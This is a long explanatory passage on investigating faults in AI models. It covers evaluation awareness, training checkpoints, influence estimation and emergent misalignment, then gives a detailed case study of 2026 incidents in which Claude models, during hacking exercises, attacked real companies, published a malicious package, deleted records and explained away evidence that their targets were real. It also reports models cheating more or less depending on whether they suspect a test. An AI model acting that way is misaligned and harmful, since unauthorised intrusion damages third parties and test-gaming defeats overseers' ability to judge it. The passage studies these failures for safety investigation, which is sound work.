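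Such results concern the worst case and usually an exact answer, such as the smallest possible circuit. Investigators can often manage without an exact answer. They can patch one component at a time, starting with whole layers and then looking more closely at those that matter, and use fast approximations in large models. The computing required by the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows roughly with the square of the number of locations it considers, far more slowly than the number of combinations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for the circuits that automated searches find. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually don't claim to have found the smallest circuit. An investigator can make useful progress with a circuit that is good enough, but shouldn't present it as the only one.

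### When the model suspects a test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which a driver hardly turns when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the emissions controls fully on only during the tests. On the road, the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on roads.

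A language model can also treat a test differently from real use, even if nobody programmed it to. OpenAI found that as it trained o3 and later models, they reasoned more and more about how someone might be grading or overseeing them. It calls this metagaming.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of a test, and less when researchers added it. peralice (2026) describes a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that tested the effect of a single line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial environment and took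 a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

But models can also behave worse in a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six OpenAI models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how well the models respected warnings in a test and in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of the models' test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

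Much of the difference seems to come from what the models thought was being tested. Models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they should resist malicious instructions hidden in their input succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately and tested only six models. Still, an investigator can't correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by assuming it behaved better than usual.

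How far this affects a re-enactment depends on what the investigator restores. Recomputing the activations from a recorded transcript is safe, because the model receives exactly the text it received at the time. The first step after a restart from an unedited transcript is also safe, because the text arouses the same suspicion, if any, as it did in the original run. Later steps depend on tool results that someone has to invent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company restarts agents from real sessions and has a second language model simulate the tools, using the recorded commands and a snapshot of the files. An inconsistency in the simulated results can reveal that the environment is artificial.

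In a re-enactment of one of the Claude incidents of 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues excluded results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

Access to a network's internals can partly address a problem Volkswagen's regulators also faced, that a system may behave better when it detects a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this access to detect suspicion a model doesn't write down, and to steer its activations during alignment tests, as testers did with Claude Mythos Preview. If the model behaves much worse once steering has reduced its suspicion, the ordinary test made it look safer than it was. But steering may also push the network into an unnatural state, which could itself cause the change in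 behavior.

Detecting that a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show how that suspicion affected its behaviour. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic used interpretability tools to review transcripts of its tests, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

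Comparing tests with real use is the equivalent of driving the car on the road. OpenAI did this and found that models that scored better on the test of warnings also tended to do better in practice, even though the test gave the wrong overall rate. A re-enactment may similarly be more reliable for comparing two versions of a prompt than for estimating how often a failure happens. The comparison works best if both versions look equally like a test. Adding a prominent warning to one of them may lower its failure rate simply because the warning makes the situation look like a test.

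## Using saved checkpoints to trace a fault to its training

Reruns might show that an agent deletes folders because they have "old" in their names, but they can't show how it came to treat such folders as rubbish. To find that out, investigators can go back through the model's saved checkpoints and look for the point at which the fault appeared. If they have enough computing power, they can also restart training from an earlier checkpoint, change something and see whether the fault appears again.

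### What it takes to resume training exactly

The weights alone are enough to run an earlier version of a model, but not to continue its training as before. Most developers train language models with a variant of gradient descent called Adam, which takes account of earlier steps as well as the current one. At each step, the software runs the model on a batch of training examples and calculates a gradient g for every weight, which measures how fast the error rises as that weight increases. It then updates two running averages:

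m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The constants β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.95, determine how quickly the effect of old gradients fades. The software then changes the weight w by a small amount:

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full method also corrects both averages for the number of steps so far, which matters mostly at the start. If two copies of a model had identical weights but different values of m and v, training on the same batch would change their weights differently.

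For an exact restart, someone must therefore have saved:

- the weights, at the precision used in training;
- m and v for every weight, and the step count (together called the optimiser state);
- the planned changes in the learning rate, and how far the run had got through them;
- the order of the training data, and the position reached;
- the state of any random number generators;
- the training software, the type and number of chips, and the way the software divided the work among them.

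A training run can resume incorrectly without producing an error message. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software. The system found five such faults. In one, the software failed to restore the step count when it resumed training GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model. The loss (the average prediction error) then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. An investigator who resumed training with this fault could easily mistake its effect for that of a deliberate change.

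Rounding can also make a replayed training run differ from the original, just as it can change the text a finished model generates. *DASH* (2026) reports that ordinary attention routines make gradients differ between identical runs by about one part in 10,000, and that these differences can accumulate. Deterministic routines remove them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routines that make training repeatable bit for bit with little overhead. Its developers wanted this repeatability partly for debugging.

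Full checkpoints take up a lot of space. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives enough detail for an estimate. The final weights of the largest model occupy 758 gigabytes at two bytes each. A checkpoint that held the weights and the optimizer's m and v values at four bytes each would need about 4.5 terabytes. The team saved one roughly every 250 steps of a 450,000-step run, so keeping them all would have taken about 8,000 terabytes. It deleted most of the older ones, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps.

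### Searching for the moment a fault appeared

Suppose a developer has kept 1,000 checkpoints, and the last has a fault that the first does not. An investigator tests checkpoint 500, then checkpoint 250 if it has the fault or 750 if it doesn't. Each test halves the remaining range. Because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, about 10 tests are enough to find two neighbouring checkpoints, one without the fault and one with it. Programmers use the same method to find the change that introduced a bug.

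This works only if the fault stays once it appears. If it appeared at checkpoint 200, disappeared at 400 and came back at 800, the test at 500 would find nothing, and the investigator would end up studying its return at 800.

The tests also have to be reliable, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 10 are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Testing each checkpoint three times and taking the majority result raises this to about 93%, as long as the errors are random.

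In practice, measurements can fluctuate enough between checkpoints to mislead an investigator. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) followed a small behaviour through six checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model, from a series whose training the research institute Ai2 has made public. Researchers gave the model 30 prompts in which each of four labels appeared once, and counted how often it answered with a label. Early in training, it did so for between 60% and 73% of the prompts. At the three later checkpoints, the figure was 13%, then 3%, then 17%, and the last two differ by only four prompts. The behaviour clearly changed partway through training, but an investigator who had decided in advance to count only a share below 15% as a change would have tested the final checkpoint and concluded that nothing had happened.

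Testing many checkpoints and looking at the whole curve is safer. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) did this with 45 checkpoints from OLMo 2, counting the attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. The count stayed at around 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens of training, then rose quickly to between 300 and 449. The dating method, which ignored brief spikes, placed the change at step 480,000. Repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints would have needed about six tests instead of 45, but wouldn't have shown whether the change was sudden or gradual.

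Some faults can't be measured at early checkpoints. A model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict ordinary text, and only later learns to follow instructions and use tools. A checkpoint from pretraining can't do the work of the agent that deleted the backup, so it can't make the same mistake. An investigator could put each early checkpoint through the later stages of training and then test the result, but this multiplies the computation required.

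Even a successful search may leave far too much data to read. In the largest K2-Horizon model's training, 250 steps covered about 8.4 billion tokens, roughly the length of 80,000 novels. The checkpoints the team usually kept were about 168 billion tokens apart.

### Loss spikes and the PaLM experiment

During the training of large models, the loss sometimes jumps and then falls back. Google saw such spikes, roughly 20 according to *COPUS* (2026), while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that it described in 2022. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike. They then skipped some 200 to 500 batches of data, including those the model had read just before and during the spike, and the spike did not recur.

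The skipped data was not enough to cause the spike by itself, although this result alone would suggest that the data was bad. The engineers later fed the same data to the model from a different state, and it caused no spike. Molybog and colleagues conclude that the cause was a combination of particular batches and a particular state of the training run.

This is a clear counterfactual test of a training cause, and it has no close equivalent in the crash investigations described earlier. The engineers first restarted from the same state with different data, then used the same data with a different state. To complete the comparison, they would also need to restart from the same state with the same data and see whether the spike came back, since it might have happened by chance.

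The K2-Horizon team did this repeatedly. Around step 199,555, the loss rose to roughly 20 times its usual level of 0.9, so the team restarted training from a checkpoint 55 steps earlier. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and training passed the same point without a spike. If the software had been bit-exact and the data identical, the longer replay would have spiked too, so something must have differed, possibly only the rounding errors that built up over 3,500 steps. New spikes soon followed, and the team restarted the run more than 40 times from step 200,500 before getting past them from an earlier checkpoint.

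Other developers disagree about how much the data is to blame for spikes, and they may be describing different kinds of spike. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to passages with very little variety, such as one token repeated throughout. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also links spikes to repeated sequences, and its developers eliminated many spikes by ignoring such text. But a sequence that caused a spike could fail to cause one after the data was reshuffled, or in a smaller model. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping the batches that set off a spike in a 162-million-weight model only delayed the instability. Molybog and colleagues trace the underlying fault to Adam itself, which can enter a state where it takes large steps in directions almost unrelated to the one that reduces the error.

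A loss spike is also unusually easy to investigate, because the training software already records the loss at every step and the trigger usually lies only a few steps back. Developers don't record an agent's willingness to delete backups at every step, so that kind of fault is harder to trace.

### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct way to test whether a document caused a fault is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights, and that each run took about 15,000 hours on one NVIDIA A100 chip. Testing 1,000 documents one at a time on models of that size would take 15 million hours, which would cost $30 million at $2 an hour. The largest models cost far more to train, and their data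 sets contain billions of documents.

Retraining a model once wouldn't be enough to identify what caused a fault, because training is sensitive to small disturbances. Chang and colleagues retrained a small model from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. Its safety failures had a correlation of 0.844 with the original's, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for a model trained with a new random seed. For two models built on the same pretraining run, the correlation was 0.985.

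Deterministic software would let a developer repeat the original run exactly. But removing any document disturbs the steps that follow, so a single rerun without a document wouldn't isolate that document's effect. A fair test needs several runs without the suspect document and several without an irrelevant document of the same length.

Retraining is more practical when investigators suspect a whole source of data or a short, late stage of training. They can then restart from the checkpoint before that stage and leave the source out.

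### Estimating influence

Most researchers estimate the effect of removing an example instead of retraining. The best-known method uses influence functions, which come from statistics. Let θ stand for all the model's weights, z for a training example and ℓ for the model's error on it. Let f be some measure of the behaviour under investigation, such as the model's score for "delete" minus its score for "keep". The influence of z on f is

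I(z) = −∇f(θ) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ)

∇ is the gradient with respect to every weight. I(z) is positive if the adjustment that makes the model better at predicting z also makes it more likely to delete. The matrix H describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change. Dividing a gradient by H gives an estimate of how far the finished weights would have moved. A model with 7 billion weights has an H with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

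For simple statistical models, the formula closely predicts the effect of retraining without a given example. It assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which isn't true of neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats influence as a measure of how the trained model would respond if an example were given more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

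To check the estimates, researchers commonly train about 100 models, each on a random half of the data, and see whether the influence scores predict how those models rank on a test passage. A correlation of 1 means the predicted ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is unrelated to the actual one. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best correlation of 0.11 for its method on a model with 14 million weights, even after a wide search for good settings. Other methods may do better, but an investigator shouldn't rely on any of them without such a check, and training 100 copies of a large commercial model is impractical.

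A high score may also be hard to interpret. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data divided so that the researchers knew which examples should matter for a point of grammar or a fact. Influence functions picked out examples that were relevant on average but did not always have the property being tested. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the actual effects of removing examples or giving them more weight.

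A more exact method is MAGIC, which can compute influence exactly, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). But it needs a separate calculation backwards through the whole training run for each prediction, which makes it impractical for explaining thousands of answers. Someone investigating a single accident needs only one such calculation, although it would probably take at least as much computation as the original training.

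### Searching the data, and OpenAI's goblins

Investigators can also search the training data for examples that resemble the fault. This takes little compute, but they need to know what to look for. Descriptions of activations helped Anthropic's researchers find badly translated prompts in Opus 4.6's training data, mainly by suggesting what to search for.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of a fault that nobody had planted. In November 2025, after complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar with users, OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits. Since that model's launch, the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

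OpenAI then compared training answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the data sets. This didn't explain why goblins also appeared for other users, so the team tracked how often the words appeared during training. Their use increased by nearly the same proportion whether or not the model had instructions to be nerdy, so the habit had apparently spread from one setting to the rest. Later training could also strengthen it, because developers reuse a model's answers as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

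The explanation is convincing, but it rests mostly on correlations. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the reward to confirm it. It also helped the investigation that anyone could count occurrences of the fault by searching for a word, but months still passed between the first check and the explanation, and GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause.

Searching for suspicious documents won't help if the cause is a bug in the training software. Wen and colleagues found that the software for GLM-5.3-Flash left the token that ends a reply out of the training target. As a result, the model did not learn when to stop, even though every document was fine and the loss fell as usual.

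### How OpenAI diagnosed emergent misalignment

Researchers have had their clearest success with a fault caused by fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a smaller data set. In early 2025, a group led by Jan Betley fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the group called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues sought to explain this effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

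The researchers first varied the data. For each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models fine-tuned on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those fine-tuned on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers could repeat this retraining test many times because each fine-tune was small, whereas retraining a whole model takes far more computation.

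The researchers next looked for what had changed inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They had trained it on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary pretraining text. They ran 44 questions likely to bring out bad behaviour through the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They took 1,000 candidates from this comparison, steered the model with each one, and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

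The most powerful of the 10 was a feature the researchers called "toxic persona", which, in ordinary text, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others were related to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their bad behaviour. The change in this one feature also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

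These results suggest how bad coding examples could produce a model that recommends robbery. During pretraining, GPT-4o had presumably learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Strengthening a villainous character is one way to make insecure code more likely, so gradient descent strengthened it, which made the character's other habits more likely too. Results from reinforcement learning also support this explanation. Models trained that way became misaligned even though their only signal was a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. Some mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their chains of thought.

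The researchers then reversed the behaviour by taking a model that had become misaligned through insecure code and training it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%. But a model repaired with health advice was more likely to go on writing insecure code than one repaired with secure code, so the repair had apparently removed the general misalignment more thoroughly than the coding habit that caused it. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't quite returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

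The diagnosis was also incomplete. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity had fallen most during fine-tuning. Strengthening some of these also made misaligned models behave well, so the fine-tuning had weakened a helpful character as well as strengthening a malicious one. Many of these features, when suppressed, did little to make the original model misbehave, so an investigator who tested only whether a feature could produce the fault would have missed them.

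### Why months of mixed training are harder to trace

The OpenAI researchers chose the data that caused the misalignment and explained how it did so. An investigator of a real accident normally starts with the behaviour and has to find both the data that caused it and how it led to that behaviour.

Wang and colleagues list several other reasons theirs was an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had a set of questions that brought it out. Another model could recognise it, and they didn't need many samples to see it. The fine-tuning was brief, so the network still represented most things as before, and one sparse autoencoder worked on the versions from before and after it. After long training, the same feature may no longer mean the same thing, and researchers may need tools that learn features from both versions at once.

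The narrow data helped too. If a model has just read 6,000 examples of insecure code and little else, the change responsible for its new behaviour is likely to be among the largest. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tries to make the comparison more precise by cancelling out changes that only reflect the subject of the examples. In ordinary training, though, thousands of changes happen together. A model improves at chemistry, learns a new file format and becomes a little more willing to delete things, all from the same mixed batches, and comparing two checkpoints shows all these changes at once.

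A modern model's training history may not be a single sequence of checkpoints that an investigator can search. The K2-Horizon team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in the next stage. The team then made five copies, trained each by reinforcement learning for a different kind of work, and merged their weights into one model before a final round of fine-tuning. To trace a fault back through the merger, an investigator would have to test all five branches. If none of them had the fault, the merger might have created it.

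Investigators who measure only a model's behaviour may also date a fault too late. In OpenAI's experiments mixing bad examples with good ones, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. Bad answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. These results came from separate fine-tunes, not successive checkpoints of one run, but a fault could develop in the same way over time. Testing only the model's answers would then identify the checkpoint where the behaviour became visible, but the model might have trained on the data responsible much earlier.

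## A full investigation: the Claude cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain why its models had broken into other organisations' computers. It investigated using the models' weights, complete transcripts, tools for reading activations, saved checkpoints and training records, and published the results on 9 September as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Six weeks earlier, it had explained the same events mainly from what the models wrote and reached a different conclusion.

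### The four incidents

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer system and retrieve hidden text. Developers use these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block such work. Irregular, an outside company, had built the practice systems. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic also didn't tell them which systems they were allowed to attack.

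- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its practice target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the target on the internet and broke into another company's system, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
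- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the hidden text in its practice target, but found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In the most aggressive, it downloaded users' data and deleted records.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable in January 2026. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

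The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic itself began looking only after OpenAI disclosed in July that OpenAI's models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 transcripts and found three incidents within two days. The search missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for outside investigators. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic could look for more cases in runs it had already recorded, whereas the investigators of the Boeing 737 rudder fault had to wait for it to occur in another aircraft.

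### The July account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first explanation, described the incidents on 30 July as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, so it thought they had arguably been reasonable to assume that real systems were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three models then involved, had stopped by itself. Opus 4.7, the oldest, had recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better.

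This account relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. Taken at face value, this reasoning shows an honest mistake, and earlier cases made such an explanation seem likely. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, notes that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour by models have mostly found benign explanations.

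A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two probable faults in the models themselves. One was motivated reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, which the September assessment calls biased reasoning. The other was recklessness, or willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet established whether the models knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real.

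### What Mythos 5 wrote and how it answered questions

The transcript shows each action Mythos 5 took. The researchers wanted to know whether it had mistaken the internet for a simulation or had enough evidence to recognize that it was real.

They began by reading Mythos 5's chain of thought over the 1,881 actions of the run. At action 81, the model wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups. At the next action, it wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. In five places, it noted that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, although none of those steps was harmful. It never systematically tested which was true. Anthropic warns that a chain of thought is an imperfect guide, because models don't write down everything that influences them.

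To find out whether the evidence was clear enough, the researchers took the results Mythos 5 had received from its tools and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had described only about 1% that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address whether the system was real for the other 27%.

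The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the 1% counts Mythos 5's unprompted remarks. Mythos 5, unlike the copies, had also read Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation. Mythos 5 should have given that statement less weight as contrary evidence accumulated, but it kept attributing nearly everything to the simulation.

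The researchers also cut the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, around action 70, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package. It also changed abruptly when the software condensed the earlier transcript to save space, falling to almost nothing the first time and jumping to about 40% the second.

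Other comparisons produced smaller differences. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers immediately after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share rose from 13% to 27%. When the model conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When challenged, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 2% at most.

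Anthropic argues that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. The model may instead have had no settled belief to report and worked out a new answer each time from the text it was given. This reading fits the method's main limitation, which is that the wording of a question changed the answers. "What's going on?" often got a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

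### What Mythos 5 did when researchers changed the evidence

The researchers next tested whether evidence changed the model's actions as well as its words. They restarted the run at action 58, before Mythos 5 had done any harm, and at action 67, just before it committed to publishing the package. They edited the tool results to suggest either a real system or a fake one, for example by changing the details of a security certificate, and let the model continue for five turns.

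At action 67, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when it saw evidence of a real system. But it went outside the exercise in about 45% of replays regardless of the evidence. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, and the evidence again had no clear effect. In one replay, the model wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

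The researchers then added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these replays, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to publish the package. So evidence that the systems were real did affect its behavior, but it seems to have needed near-certainty before it would stop. Ordinary network software doesn't state that a machine is not a replica, however, so the model may instead have stopped because it took the line as a warning from whoever was running the exercise.

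Even telling Mythos 5 that its target is real doesn't always stop it from attacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute investigated a separate incident in which the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in the institute's experiments the model continued its attack after investigators told it that the target was a real person unrelated to the test.

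In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. That rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns and 40% with three.

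Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a model tends to continue what it has been doing for hundreds of actions, and suspects that it contributed to the biased reasoning. The intervening turns presumably came from the original run, which had no reminder. If so, the edited transcript showed the model that it had already ignored an instruction, which could have encouraged it to do so again.

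Anthropic describes two general limitations of its replays. The edits can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and neither can the tool results that another Claude model invented to keep the longer replays going. Many replays also began after the model had already misbehaved, so the model may partly have been continuing a pattern in the text.

### What the activations added

The researchers also checked Mythos 5's activations for signs that the model represented the internet as real while writing that it was fake. They used NLAs, which describe activations in sentences, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a chosen word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the lens picked up words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

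At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly referred to its environment as simulated. At 44 of these (19%), an NLA description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, the description stated that a real one had loaded.

But NLAs can invent details, and they normally start as copies of the model under study. Copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the evidence to be real when shown it in isolation. A description could therefore contain the NLA's own judgement about the payment page, even if Mythos 5 made no such judgement during the run.

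The researchers also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them (4%), the NLA descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these descriptions may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated. Anthropic considers the activation readings inconclusive by themselves and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully match its internal state.

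### Replaying the research model's decision to stop

In July, the internal research model had looked the best behaved because it stopped without prompting. The researchers restarted its run at the point where it had recognised a real company and let it continue for up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these replays.

The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions, because 0.945¹² ≈ 0.51. But if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

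The company's real name contributed to the decision. When the researchers replaced it with an invented one, the model never backed off. They also inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning. The model always backed off if the sentence stated that the situation was real, never if it stated that the situation was a simulation, and 14% of the time if it was neutral.

The research model had tried harder than Mythos 5 to find out where it was. After losing its target, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. The evidence included genuine security certificates, but also some replies that arrived implausibly fast. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run. In 75% of the researchers' replays of the deliberation, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation,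 so its original conclusion was typical.

The model conceded at least some bias in every follow-up answer, and in 28% of them it switched to concluding that the environment was real. These concessions are weak evidence because the question was worded as an accusation that the model had explained away inconvenient results, and language models often agree with the person questioning them. NLA descriptions suggested rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but then carried on. The researchers found no reliable sign of rationalisation in comparable answers where the model stopped.

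The instructions also seem to have mattered. In another set of replays, the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. In every replay, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When they restarted it from a later point, while it was deliberating about the internet, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. Originally, the research model had no such option, and the early version of Opus 4.6 had one that didn't work.

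### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that it had reached a real website with real users. When the researchers interrupted the run with questions, in 89% of its answers it said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it had permission to access the system. Its usual explanation was that the company had probably made an arrangement with the exercise's organisers. It had little reason to think so beyond the shared name and being able to reach the site.

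The researchers added evidence that the company was real, a registration record showing that the business was years old, but this made almost no difference. Opus 4.7 still engaged with the site in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. When they instead added a banner stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading without changing anything. A more forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per version, in which case the difference between 69% and 67% is a single replay.

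Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission on its own in only 1.5% of reruns. But when the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always acknowledged that it had none. The immediate cause of its attack was apparently a careless assumption that it had permission, which it could correct when asked about it.

Anthropic examined the early Opus 4.6 less closely, partly because it had trained that model on a substantially different mix of tasks. The model never described its surroundings as simulated or questioned its authority. It referred to its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. Anthropic is less worried about this incident because the model repeatedly tried to stop.

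### Why the diagnosis changed

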